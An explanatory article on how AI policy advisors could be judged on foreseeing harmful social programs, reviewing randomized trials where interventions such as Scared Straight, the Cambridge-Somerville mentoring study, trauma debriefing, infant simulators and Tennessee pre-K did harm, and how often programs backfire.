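# AI policy advice on social programs that can do harm

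## What a reversed effect is and what an AI policy advisor does

"Scared Straight" programs take teenagers who have broken the law, or seem likely to, on prison visits, where inmates describe life inside to deter them from crime. Cochrane, an organization that specializes in reviews of trials, examined nine randomized trials in *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* and found that the visits led to more offending than doing nothing.

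Public officials have begun to try out large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to help them make decisions on social policy. An AI policy advisor is an AI system, usually a large language model, that summarizes evidence, forecasts effects or recommends programs to decision-makers. They need to know whether they can trust such an advisor when a program might do harm, and how to find out before acting on its advice. An advisor may be accurate about social programs on average and still fail to foresee the harmful ones, so its ability to foresee harm needs separate evidence.

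### How researchers measure what a program does

The treatment effect of a program is the difference between people's outcomes with the program and what the same people's outcomes would have been without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the program, so researchers estimate the missing outcome from other people. In a randomized trial, they assign people to the program at random. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the program, within a margin of error they can calculate.

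Suppose 1,000 children apply to a tutoring program and a lottery picks the 500 who get in. A year later the tutored children average 52 points on a test and the others average 50, so the estimated effect is 2 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how spread out the scores are, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 20 points, the effect is 2/20, or 0.10 SD, roughly enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Dividing by the SD puts effects on tests, earnings and arrests on one scale, though 0.10 SD of one may matter far more than 0.10 SD of another.

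Luck alone could have produced the 2 points. With 500 children on each side, the standard error (the typical error from the draw) is 20 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.26 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −0.5 to 4.5 points. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if tutoring did nothing, is about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 2,000 children on each side, the same 2 points would have a p-value of about 0.002. Significance is therefore a poor guide to an effect's importance, because it also depends on the size of the trial.

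Now suppose that tutoring raises the scores of 60% of the children by 6 points and lowers those of the other 40% by 4. The average effect is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4, which is still 2 points. Effects that differ between people, groups or places are heterogeneous, and the share of participants whom a program leaves worse off is the fraction harmed, here 40%. The average would be the same if every child had gained 2 points, so researchers can't work out the fraction harmed from the average alone. They can estimate it more closely if they recorded something beforehand, such as age, that separates the children who gain from those who lose. A harmful program is one that leaves its participants worse off on average on a stated outcome, so the tutoring program does not qualify even though it harms 40% of the children.

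In real trials, people do not always do what the lottery assigns them to do. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families who had applied to oversubscribed sites of Tennessee's prekindergarten (pre-K) program for four-year-olds. Of the 1,852 children offered a place, 244 never attended, and 389 of the 1,138 on the waiting list got in anyway. Comparing the children by offer keeps the groups comparable but understates the effect of attending, because the offer raised attendance by only about 53 percentage points. In sixth-grade math, the effect of an offer was −0.178 SD. Scaled up by a factor of about 1.9 to correct for this, the effect of attending was −0.333 SD. Both numbers are correct, but an advisor that confuses them will misstate the harm by a factor of nearly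 two.

### Five kinds of reversal

A reversal is a result in the opposite direction from what people expected, or from what earlier studies or other settings showed. The word covers at least five situations, and an advisor needs different knowledge for each.

People expected Scared Straight to help, but it did harm. Their expectation came from common sense, and the trials need not have contradicted any earlier study. In *Intuition is not evidence* (2015), the psychologists Wilson and Juarez argue that, because they sound right, many programs spread widely before anyone tests them properly. They call the programs that backfire "iatrogenic", a medical word for treatments that cause harm. They also point out that an Oscar-winning documentary and a television series presented Scared Straight favorably. Language models learn from what people have written, so they may pick up the intuition that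 such programs work along with the evidence against it.

A reversal can also happen when a rigorous study overturns weaker, favorable ones. Most research on the lasting effects of pre-K compares children who attended with children who did not. Durkin and colleagues note that the families who enroll their children tend to have advantages already. Researchers can mistake the effects of those advantages for effects of the program. In Georgia, for example, a study that matched attenders with similar nonattenders found better third-grade scores among low-income children who had attended, but it had no measure of the children's skills before pre-K. The Tennessee trial, which does not have this weakness, found an effect in the opposite direction.

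The matter is still not settled. *Does Pre-K Give Kids a Lasting Edge?* (Heubeck and Vilcarino, 2026) reported on a new study of about 30,000 children in Florida, in which those who had attended public pre-K did better in third grade than those who had attended childcare centers or family childcare. No lottery assigned these children, so family differences may explain part of the gap. The comparison group also differs from the one in Tennessee, where 63% of the children who did not attend and whose parents gave interviews had been in home-based care with a parent, relative or other person. Public pre-K could be better than a childcare center and worse than home, in which case the two findings would not conflict.

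A type of program can also have opposite effects in different places. *Diverse Paths to College Success* (Cohodes and Pineda, 2024) used the admission lotteries of 24 Massachusetts charter schools, which are public schools run independently of the local district. Two years after the lottery, attending an urban charter school had raised math scores by 0.46 SD, while attending a nonurban one had lowered them by 0.11 SD. Location itself probably didn't cause the difference, since most of the urban schools had long days and strict discipline, the nonurban ones followed a variety of models, and the pupils came from very different backgrounds. But the nonurban schools also raised the share of pupils who earned a bachelor's degree within six years of their expected high-school graduation by about 10 percentage points, from 50%. Whether an advisor called these schools harmful or recommended them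 would therefore depend on whether it judged them by test scores or by degrees.

Effects can also run in opposite directions for different groups within one trial. Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment of the 1990s, offered randomly selected families in public housing a voucher to move to a neighborhood with less poverty. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) found in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* that children under 13 at the time of the lottery had incomes $1,624 higher in their mid-twenties if their families were offered this voucher. Those aged 13 to 18 had incomes an estimated $967 lower if their families received the offer. But most of the differences among the older children were not statistically significant, so the safer reading is that the gains shrink with age and may become losses.

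Claims of this kind need care because anyone who splits a trial into enough groups is likely to find a "significant" result by chance. If a program does nothing and researchers test 20 independent groups at the 0.05 threshold, they have a 64% chance of at least one such result. Chetty and colleagues guarded against this by using earlier work to set their hypothesis about younger children in advance, and by testing whether chance could explain the whole set of group results.

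In the Tennessee trial, children who attended pre-K were ahead at the end of it, especially in literacy. Most of the gains had gone by the end of kindergarten. By third grade, children who had been offered a place were behind in math by 0.119 SD, and by sixth grade the gap had grown to 0.178 SD. A common way of evaluating pre-K cannot detect this reversal, because it compares children who have just finished the program with slightly younger children who are just starting it, and a year later both groups have attended. An advisor that learned mainly from such evaluations would have good reason to expect benefits at kindergarten entry, but no basis for expecting them in sixth grade.

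One policy can show several of these patterns together. *Does Arrest Deter Domestic Violence*, a summary of research on police policy, reports that arresting suspects reduced violence in some cities and among employed people, but increased it in other cities and among the unemployed. Arrest also reduced violence in the short run but could increase it later. The question is still open. In *Deterrence or Backlash?*, Amaral, Dahl and colleagues (2026) studied more than 124,000 emergency calls in the English West Midlands, where chance partly determines which officer is sent and some officers arrest more readily than others. They found that an arrest cut further calls over the next year by 51%.

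A null result, in which researchers find no statistically significant effect, is none of these. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models on published economics findings, uses four labels: a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, no significant effect, and mixed effects. A result's label can depend on how the sample is weighted. The estimated effect of being offered a pre-K place in Tennessee on third-grade reading scores was −0.062 SD (p = 0.146), a null result. When Durkin and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the program's children statewide, the estimate became −0.097 SD (p = 0.027), a significant negative effect.

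A null result also doesn't show that a program does nothing. The trial may have been too small, or gains and losses may have canceled out. Sometimes the two groups had nearly the same experience. A lottery study of pre-K in Boston found no third-grade differences, but 72% of the children who missed their first choice attended another of the city's pre-K programs, and only about 3% attended no preschool. An advisor that reads "no evidence that it works" as "it backfires" is also mistaken, and may talk officials out of a useful program.

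### Three jobs of an advisor

Of the advisor's jobs, reporting known evidence has the clearest standard, because others can check its account against the studies. The advisor has to find the relevant trials, give the direction and size of the effects, and explain which people, places and dates they apply to. It can fail by citing a dozen favorable comparisons and leaving out the one randomized trial.

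Forecasting concerns programs that nobody has tested yet. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, built a model to predict which of China's "flexible" workers, who are outside regular employment, would enroll in a pension. They did so because pilot programs are expensive and standard statistical methods can be unreliable for policies that do not exist yet, reasons that apply widely. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gives language models a trial's pre-registration, the public description that researchers file before they know the results. She asks the models for the expected effect and an 80% predictive interval, a range that should contain the result with 80% probability. Other researchers have a language model answer in the role of the people in a study, and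 compare the answers with and without the program.

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. If a study's results came out before that date, the training data may include them, and a correct "forecast" may be recalled rather than predicted. This problem is called contamination. Vivalt therefore used results that first became public after the cutoffs that the models' makers report.

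Recommending an action requires more than evidence, because someone has to weigh costs, alternatives and the interests of different people. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how four commercial models divide a hypothetical social budget among twelve areas of spending in Spain and Germany. No trial could show that one division is correct. An advisor could describe the Massachusetts charter schools perfectly and still give parents bad advice if it assumed they cared about test scores when they cared about degrees. An advisor with a poor forecast might still give sensible advice, such as recommending a small trial first.

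Even good advice may change nothing if people ignore it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should study predictions, the decisions people make with them, and the eventual outcomes as separate things. It cites a large pilot study in which randomly selected caseworkers received a tool that suggested the best employment program for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

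### What it means to trust an advisor

To deserve trust, an advisor has to be right often enough about the direction of effects, be honest about its uncertainty, and give better advice than the source it would replace.

A test of an advisor should first check whether it predicts the direction of effects, because an error in size usually wastes money, while an error in direction can injure the people a program is meant to help. But the overall share of correct directions is misleading. If 10 programs in 100 are harmful, an advisor that always predicts a benefit could be right about the other 90 and miss every harmful one. This imbalance is realistic, since Vivalt found relatively few negative effects among the results she collected. A fair test has to count how many of the harmful programs the advisor flagged and how many of its warnings were false. A useful forecaster of effect sizes should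 also come closer to the results than someone who always predicts no effect, a minimum standard called the zero reference. How accurate the advisor must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, including blocking a good program.

An advisor that is honest about uncertainty is, first, calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. About 80 of every 100 of its 80% intervals should contain the result, and about one in five of the programs it gives a one-in-five chance of harm should turn out harmful. An advisor can be calibrated over all programs and still fail on the harmful ones. If 10 of 100 programs are harmful, 80 of its intervals could contain the result while all 10 harmful programs are among the 20 it got wrong. An honest advisor also makes clear whether it is recalling a trial or guessing.

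The third condition depends on what officials would do otherwise. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the rules and habits that an organization would follow without the new tool. Vivalt points out that where no trial exists, an AI forecast only has to improve on a human one. That may be easy if the human forecast is the kind of intuition that spread Scared Straight. The standard is higher where a trial is feasible, because an official who can run one has much less reason to act on a forecast alone. Wilson and Juarez note that officials can often deliver a program to most people while holding back a smaller, randomly chosen group for comparison.

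## Randomized trials in which help did harm

Researchers have found harm in randomized trials of mentoring, prison visits, counseling after trauma, lessons with infant dolls, and pre-K. Some of these findings are well supported, while others depend on a few comparisons picked out of many. An AI advisor that cites them as equally good evidence will mislead the officials who rely on it.

### A mentoring program from the 1930s

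Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught social ethics at Harvard, believed a devoted adult friend could steer a boy away from crime. In 1935 he founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in two cities next to Boston to test that belief. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first randomized experiment in criminology. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred boys aged 5 to 13, some "difficult" and some "average". Psychologists matched 650 of them into 325 pairs on health, family, temperament and other traits, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counselor.

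The program ran from 1939 to 1945. Counselors visited each family about twice a month, for five and a half years on average, and offered whatever help seemed useful. Over half of the boys had tutoring, more than 100 had medical or psychiatric attention, and a quarter went to summer camp, according to Thingfinder's *Although the participants liked the program, its measured outcomes were negative* (2022), a blog post that quotes the later follow-up at length. The control group received no services.

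Three years after the program ended, 96 treated boys and 92 untreated boys had appeared in court. By 1956, courts had convicted 107 treated and 95 untreated men of a serious crime, though the treated men had slightly fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). None of these differences was statistically significant. The people who ran the study thought benefits would probably appear as the boys matured.

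Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, traced 480 of the men in the mid-1970s. In *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, McCord (1978) reported that the program seemed to have had negative side effects on crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. Her son recalls in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that she had been convinced she would find benefits. The results surprised her so much that she restarted the analysis from scratch.

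The detailed figures are less dramatic than that list. Gottfredson (2010) points out in *Deviancy training* that equal numbers of treated and untreated men had a conviction, and that 9.5% of each group had died. But among men with a criminal record, 78% of the treated and 67% of the untreated had committed at least two crimes. Among the dead, the treated men had died six years younger on average. Of the men who answered a questionnaire, 29% of the treated and 43% of the untreated had white-collar or professional jobs.

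Counts in an article from the NZ Skeptics society add up to 168 convicted adults in each group. With groups of that size, the 11-point gap in repeat offending has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. That would be respectable evidence if McCord had chosen this comparison in advance, but she looked at many outcomes, and several showed no difference. The comparison also leaves out everyone without a record. The program could have changed who ended up with one, so the coin toss no longer guarantees that the two groups being compared are alike. Also, fewer than half of the men in each group returned the questionnaire on jobs and health.

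Another weakness dates from 1942, when wartime shortages led the project to drop 72 pairs. Gottfredson reports that staff retired treated boys who were doing well and needed little help, along with their partners. The treated boys who remained would have been those with more problems, while their partners were not chosen that way. Welsh and colleagues give other criteria, such as how far away a family had moved, and note that the remaining groups did not differ significantly. But Gottfredson found small differences favoring the control boys on 19 of 20 measures.

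Some of the background differences also matter for the boys' later outcomes. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that 31% of the treated boys had absent fathers, compared with 23% of the control boys, and that 10% of the treated boys had fathers with white-collar jobs, compared with 15% of the control boys. Part of the later gap in the sons' occupations may have been there from the start. One difference runs the other way, as more of the control boys had unemployed fathers.

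The same researchers searched death records up to the end of 2017, when 446 of the 506 men had died. Among 235 complete pairs, the relative risk of death (the treated men's rate divided by the untreated men's) was 1.05, with a 95% interval of 0.99 to 1.11. For death before 40, it was 1.15 (0.55 to 2.43). Welsh and colleagues concluded that the harm McCord saw in middle age did not appear in old age. The evidence that the program did not help is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm, though both estimates are in the direction of harm and the second interval includes a doubling of early deaths.

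Nobody could have forecast the later findings from what people knew in 1939. The one early warning came from Helen Witmer, who led the first evaluation with Edwin Powers. She noticed that some seriously maladjusted boys seemed worse off, and she cautioned against letting untrained workers befriend such children. In McCord's data, however, outcomes did not depend on how troubled a boy had been at the start. After 1956, a sensible forecaster would have predicted no effect.

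### Prison visits for teenagers

The evidence against Scared Straight is stronger because it comes from repeated trials of much the same program. The Cochrane review covered nine trials in the United States, with 946 people aged 14 to 20. *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary by Manchester Metropolitan University's research unit MMU PERU, reports the combined result of the seven trials with usable data. The odds of offending again were 1.68 times as high among teenagers who went on the visits, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 2.36.

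Odds are the number of people who offend divided by the number who do not, so 68% higher odds means less than a 68% rise in the number of offenders. Suppose 30 of every 100 teenagers would offend again without a visit. Their odds are 30/70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.68 gives 0.72, which corresponds to 42 offenders in every 100. That is 12 more than without a visit, a rise of 40%.

Other accounts give different figures. Wilson and Juarez write that participants were 13% more likely to commit crimes in the following months. Child Trends' *We Can't Afford Scared Straight* (2011) cites an estimate from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy that the programs worsened crime outcomes by nearly 7% and cost taxpayers and victims about $14,667 per participant. All the accounts report harm, but an advisor that quotes one of these percentages has to say what it is a percentage of.

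The trials averaged only about 105 people each and date from 1967 to 1992, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. One used an inadequate method of random assignment and another lost many of its participants, so Cochrane recalculated the result without them. Leaving out the trial with poor assignment lowered the odds ratio to 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11), and leaving out the one with high attrition raised it to 1.96 (1.25 to 3.08). Leaving out both returned it to 1.68 (1.10 to 2.58). The size of the harm is uncertain, but the finding of harm does not depend on either of these two trials.

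An advisor could have warned against prison tours for teenagers before they spread. Michigan's corrections department ran the first trial, with about 60 boys, in 1967. Within six months, 43% of those who had toured a prison were in trouble again, against 17% of the others. The famous New Jersey program began almost a decade later, and a documentary made it a national model in 1979. One small trial would not have justified certainty, but it was better evidence than any in favor of the tours. Common sense would have been misleading. Wilson and Juarez describe the intuition that a prisoner serving life could surely convince a teenager that crime has consequences, even if a parent could not.

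### Counseling soon after a trauma

Critical incident stress debriefing began in the 1980s to help firefighters and ambulance crews after terrible calls. In a typical single session, a counselor takes people back through the event and what they thought and felt, then explains which reactions to expect. Its advocates believed that talking early would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting condition of intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. Many employers adopted debriefing, and some made it compulsory.

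In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) tested a form of psychological debriefing on 133 adults in hospital with burns. Thirteen months later, 26% of those offered debriefing had PTSD, compared with 9% of the control group. But by chance, the debriefing group had more severe burns and more symptoms at the start. Both predicted a worse outcome, so these differences explain some of the gap.

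Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed up people injured in road accidents after three years. Patients who had many intrusive memories at the start tended to recover if they were not debriefed, and to stay unwell if they were. The trial was small and had lost many of its patients by then, so the finding needs confirmation, but there is a plausible explanation for it. Most people recover from a trauma within months, often with the help of family and friends. A single debriefing session may stir up the memory without giving the fear time to subside, or may teach people to see ordinary distress as a symptom.

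In another Cochrane review, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*, Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) found no sign across 15 trials that a single session prevented PTSD. They report that the odds of PTSD about a year later were 2.51 times as high with debriefing (95% interval 1.24 to 5.09), but very little of the evidence they collected bears on that figure. The lack of benefit alone is enough to support their recommendation to end compulsory debriefing.

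Defenders of debriefing object that most of these trials didn't test the method as it was designed. It was meant for groups of emergency workers, as one part of a longer program of support, but the researchers mostly gave it to individual patients who had been injured themselves. The objection is fair and limits what anyone can conclude about fire crews, but it isn't evidence that the original version works.

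In the 1980s an expert could have argued that a single early session would help or that it would do little. Clinicians knew that most people recover without treatment, which suggested little benefit. They also knew that reliving a frightening memory repeatedly with a therapist over many sessions can help, which made a single early session look promising.

### Infant dolls in schools

An infant simulator is a doll that cries at unpredictable times until someone feeds, rocks or changes it, and records how well it was cared for. Schools lend the dolls to teenagers for a few days, hoping that lost sleep will put them off early parenthood. These programs spread to many countries before anyone had published evidence of their effect on later pregnancies.

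In *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*, Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues (2016) tested a program that combined lessons with a weekend caring for a doll that simulates an infant. They randomly assigned 57 schools in Perth, Western Australia, to either the program or the usual health curriculum. Using hospital and abortion-clinic records, they followed 1,267 girls from the program schools and 1,567 from the others, from ages 13 to 15 until age 20. About 17% of the girls from the program schools became pregnant, compared with 11% of the others. After adjustment for differences in background, the relative risk was 1.36 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.67).

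This trial avoids several of the problems with the older ones. Pregnancy was its main outcome from the outset and was what the program aimed to change, and the data came from official records, which do not depend on what girls remember or choose to report. Its weak point is how it formed the groups. The researchers assigned schools rather than individual girls, and only some of the eligible girls took part, so the two groups could differ more than would be likely by chance if nearly 3,000 girls had been assigned individually, and they did differ. The relative risk without adjustment is about 1.55, so measured differences in background account for a good part of the raw gap, and unmeasured ones might account for more.

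It is also unclear why a doll would make pregnancy more likely. Some girls may have enjoyed the experience and the attention it brought, or come away thinking they could cope with a baby, but the trial did not test this. A forecaster in 2003 would have had little to work with beyond common sense and short-term surveys of attitudes, and should have said that the effect was unknown.

### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten

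The Tennessee trial is the largest of the five that randomized individuals, and its outcomes come from official records. Its third-grade reading result implies a standard error of about 0.043 SD. If the sixth-grade math estimate of −0.178 SD is about as precise, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.26 to −0.09. Durkin and colleagues also found more disciplinary trouble, somewhat worse attendance and more use of special education among the children offered places, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of one test.

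Most experts had expected the opposite, based on small, intensive programs of the 1960s and 1970s such as Perry Preschool in Michigan. The Perry study included 123 children, and those who attended the preschool went on to earn more and commit fewer crimes than those who didn't. But in a national randomized trial of Head Start, the federal preschool program and a closer precedent, researchers reported in 2010 that most of the early gains had gone by the end of first grade. An AI advisor drawing on both findings could have warned that Tennessee's gains would probably fade, but it would have had no good reason to predict that the children would fall behind.

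Home care was the usual alternative, so one possible explanation is that young children learn more from one attentive adult than in a class of twenty. Or the classes may have drilled letters and numbers, which other children soon learn in kindergarten, instead of teaching skills that matter later. Durkin and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between such explanations, and other states run their programs differently.

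### Which findings hold up

| Program | People in the trial | Follow-up | Main evidence of harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge-Somerville mentoring | 506 boys, after the 1942 cut | 30 years, and 72 for deaths | Repeat crime among men with records: 78% against 67% | One of many outcomes, in a subgroup |
| Scared Straight visits | 946 in nine trials | Mostly months | Odds ratio 1.68 (1.20 to 2.36) | Small, old trials |
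| Debriefing after burns | 133 adults | 13 months | PTSD: 26% against 9% | Groups unequal at the start |
| Infant dolls | 2,834 girls in 57 schools | To age 20 | Relative risk 1.36 (1.10 to 1.67) | Schools assigned, not girls |
| Tennessee pre-K | 2,990 children | To sixth grade | Math: −0.178 SD for an offer | One state, mostly home care as the alternative |

The evidence on prison visits holds up best to criticism, because several teams tested the idea separately and the combined result holds when the weakest studies are removed. The Tennessee result is strong evidence about pre-K in that state but much weaker evidence about pre-K elsewhere. The trial of infant dolls gives schools enough reason not to buy them, although another team should repeat it before anyone treats the size of the effect as known. It is well established that debriefing doesn't help, but not that it does harm. The evidence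 of harm is weakest in the mentoring study, the most famous of the five.

That order matters for an advisor because a program's fame as a cautionary tale is a poor guide to how good the evidence is. The evidence an official needs also depends on the decision. An official can turn down a program that costs money just because it does not help, but needs better evidence that a program does harm before closing one that families value or warning people who have already been through it.

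### Why help might do harm

The most popular explanation for the harm to young offenders is that they learn from each other. Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) call this "deviancy training" in *When interventions harm*. When one boy brags about breaking a rule and others laugh, their approval makes all of them more likely to break rules later. Dishion and his colleagues reexamined the mentoring study and found that boys who went to summer camp once did no worse than their matched partners. Boys who went more than once had about ten bad outcomes for every one among their partners.

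But counselors, rather than chance, decided which boys went to camp, and they may have sent those who were already in trouble. Weiss, Caron and colleagues, in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, add that high-risk boys did not dominate the camps, and that the "undesirable outcomes" included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which a few weeks of bragging are unlikely to cause. They also argue more broadly that an hour a week in a group adds little exposure to delinquent peers, because teenagers spend about a third of their waking hours with other teenagers, and those at risk of delinquency tend to have delinquent friends already. In 17 of 18 new statistical tests on earlier trials, they found no support for harm from group treatment or for deviancy training as its cause.

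One trial shows how easily harm can be attributed to the wrong mechanism. Researchers assigned young people on probation to a volunteer mentor, a volunteer tutor, volunteer-led group counseling or the usual supervision. Each of the three volunteer programs did worse than usual supervision on one of four outcomes. If only the counseling groups had done worse, the result would have looked like proof of peer influence. But the mentors and tutors did not bring offenders together, so the common factor may have been untrained volunteers.

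Gottfredson tried to observe the process directly. Her team randomly assigned 447 pupils at five middle schools either to an after-school program or to a monthly recreational event, and found no overall difference in behavior after a year. Observers also recorded about 3,000 five-minute stretches of the program's activities. Pupils often rewarded each other's bad behavior, especially when activities had little structure, and the adults mostly let it pass. At the site that delivered a drug-prevention course most faithfully, the popular group leader smiled and laughed at stories about drugs. Program pupils at that site came to see risky behavior as 0.30 SD more normal than their controls did. Gottfredson calls this evidence "suggestive at best" and proposes an experiment in which some leaders discourage such talk and others do not.

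Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still counts peer influence as a supported cause of the harm in the mentoring study. That teenagers influence each other is not in dispute, but it remains unclear whether a program that groups them adds enough harmful influence to outweigh its benefits. An advisor would be right to ask how a proposed program groups young offenders and who keeps order, but should not reject every group program because of this risk.

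Labeling may also explain the harm. A boy who receives help meant for future criminals may come to see himself as one, or his teachers may come to see him that way. Cabot had worried about this, so he mixed "average" boys with "difficult" ones. McCord suggested a related explanation, that years of welfare services taught the boys to think of themselves as people who need help. She also considered that they might have grown dependent on their counselors, absorbed values that clashed with their surroundings, or learned to expect more from life than they got. When she tested her explanations on the follow-up data, she found some support only for the last, since the treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages.

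A program can also do harm by disrupting an improvement that would have happened without it. Debriefing may be the clearest example, but delinquency programs could do the same, because many teenagers who break the law stop as they grow up. A forecaster therefore has to ask what would happen if officials did nothing, and whether the program could interfere with that.

Sometimes a program takes the place of something better. Tennessee's pre-K may have displaced care at home, and any program that fills school hours displaces lessons. Gottfredson describes a program in Charleston, South Carolina, that took high-risk pupils out of class in small groups for tutoring and counseling. It seems to have helped their schooling, since 76% of the twelfth graders it targeted graduated, against 42% of the controls. But treated pupils reported more drug involvement, and they scored higher on measures of problem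 behavior in six of the seven schools. Missing class could explain this harm, but so could peer influence, because the program put high-risk pupils together. The apparent benefit to their schooling is evidence against displacement as the main cause.

These mechanisms are more useful for deciding what to check before a program starts than for explaining its results afterwards. Researchers have offered at least five explanations for the results of one mentoring study, and a language model could suggest as many ways for any program to do harm, even a good one. A plausible story about harm gives an official a reason to run a trial or measure a particular outcome, but it is not evidence that the harm will happen.

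### Why observers believed the programs worked

Two-thirds of the treated men in the mentoring study who answered McCord's questionnaire said that the program had helped them. In interviews, some said that they would have gone to prison without their counselors. But only 113 of the 253 treated men replied, so those who reported a benefit make up about 30% of the group, and men with fond memories may have been more likely to reply. Even if every man had replied, none of them could have known how his life would have gone without the program. They could truthfully report that they had liked their counselors, but to find the program's effect on their lives, McCord had to compare them with the men who had no counselors.

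Professionals face the same difficulty. Depending on the school, between 62% and 94% of teachers in the Charleston program agreed that it had improved discipline. They may have been right about their schools as a whole, because the program also had a schoolwide part with good results. But they could not see from the classroom that the pupils chosen for extra help were doing worse than similar pupils who were not chosen. In a study of Dutch police officers by Carlier, Voerman and Gersons (2000), the officers were highly satisfied with debriefing, although it had not reduced their symptoms. Demand does not settle the matter either, because people also came back to programs that did not work. Homeboy Industries, a large program for former gang members in Los Angeles, may well work, but the same caution applies when its founder, the priest Greg Boyle, tells Freakonomics Radio that members would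 not come if it did not help.

Before-and-after comparisons also mislead, because they don't show how participants would have done without the program. The 1979 documentary on Scared Straight reported that 16 of 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, a success rate of 94%. James Finckenauer, a criminologist at Rutgers University, then ran a trial of the same New Jersey program. Within six months, 41% of the teenagers who had visited the prison had committed a new offense, compared with 11% of those who had not. The agencies involved did not always follow the random assignment, so the gap is uncertain. But 89% of the teenagers who had not visited committed no new offense in those six months, so the film's success rate does not show that the program worked.

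People usually enter a program when things are at their worst, and some would improve without it. Trauma symptoms fade, teenagers grow out of crime, and four-year-olds learn letters over a year whether or not they attend pre-K. A before-and-after comparison includes all of this improvement in the program's apparent effect, so a harmful program can look good if people improve in spite of it.

Testimonials also last longer than trial results. The television network A&E launched a new series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, in 2011, long after the trials. Researchers have sometimes been reluctant to publicize harm. McCord, quoted by Gottfredson, thought they feared that "all social programs will be tainted by the ones that are harmful". The fear had some basis. In 2007 an analyst from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited the mentoring study in Congress as a reason to oppose a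 bill on youth crime and gang prevention.

Language models learn from text that includes all this material, the films and grateful letters as well as the trials. A model may pick up the enthusiasm, which is the more obvious danger, but it may also pick up exaggerations of the harm from sources that look reliable. Freakonomics Radio broadcast the claim that the treated men did significantly worse on all seven of McCord's measures, although the same number of men in each group had convictions. Wilson and Juarez write that boys in the program died an average of five years sooner than the controls, but McCord's finding covered only the men who had died by middle age, about one in ten. Once nearly all the men in the study had died, the median age at death was 69 for the treated men and 70 for the controls.

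## How often programs do harm and whether results carry over

Mentoring, prison visits, debriefing, infant dolls and Tennessee's pre-K attract attention because they seem to have done harm, so they can't show how common harm is. To measure that, researchers have to count results across programs they did not choose for their bad results. In the best counts, 3 or 4 of every 100 results show statistically significant harm, and null results are about twenty times as common. An AI advisor that always warned of harm would therefore be wrong most of the time, as would one that always promised a benefit.

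### Counts from crime prevention and education

Criminologists made the most direct count of harmful results by going through 15 systematic reviews, which use fixed rules to search for every study of a question. The reviews came from the Campbell Collaboration, which does for social programs what Cochrane does for medicine. They covered 574 studies of programs such as boot camps, drug courts and anti-bullying lessons. All the studies had a comparison group, though not all were randomized. Of 645 results on crime or delinquency, 22 (3.4%) were significantly worse for the people in the program, 391 (60.6%) showed no significant difference and 232 (36%) were significantly better. Each of the 22 came from a different study, so about one study in 26 found harm.

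Harmful results were unevenly spread across the 15 reviews. Seven reviews had none, including those of mentoring and early parent training. Boot camps had 5 harmful results in 32 studies, and anti-bullying programs had 1 in 53. An advisor judging a boot camp should start from about 16% rather than 3%, although with only five harmful results, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 33%.

Scared Straight had the highest share of harmful results, with 2 in 7 studies (29%), but counting only significant results understates the evidence that it does harm. The other five studies counted as null because none was significant alone, yet in all five the teenagers who visited a prison did worse. The combined trials are good evidence that the whole approach does harm.

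Counting harmful results can also make a good type of program look bad. Drug courts, which send offenders to supervised treatment, produced 5 of the 22 harmful results, but those 5 came from a review of 154 studies in which reoffending fell by 12% on average. Ten of the 22 studies also had null or favorable results on other outcomes, so a harmful result on one measure of crime does not make a program harmful overall.

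Education has a set of trials that is less prone to selective reporting. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviews 141 randomized trials with 1.2 million pupils, funded by the Education Endowment Foundation in the UK and the National Center for Education Evaluation in the US. Both funders register outcomes in advance, hire independent evaluators and publish every result. Of the 141 main academic outcomes, one per trial, 32 were significant gains (23%), 4 were significant losses (3%) and 105 were null (74%).

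The average effect was 0.06 SD, whereas a well-known synthesis of more than 800 earlier meta-analyses had put the typical effect of an educational intervention at 0.40 SD. The 141 estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.74 SD, so Tennessee's sixth-grade math result of −0.178 SD would have been the worst. A loss in these trials means that pupils learned less than they would have with the alternative, which was often another activity.

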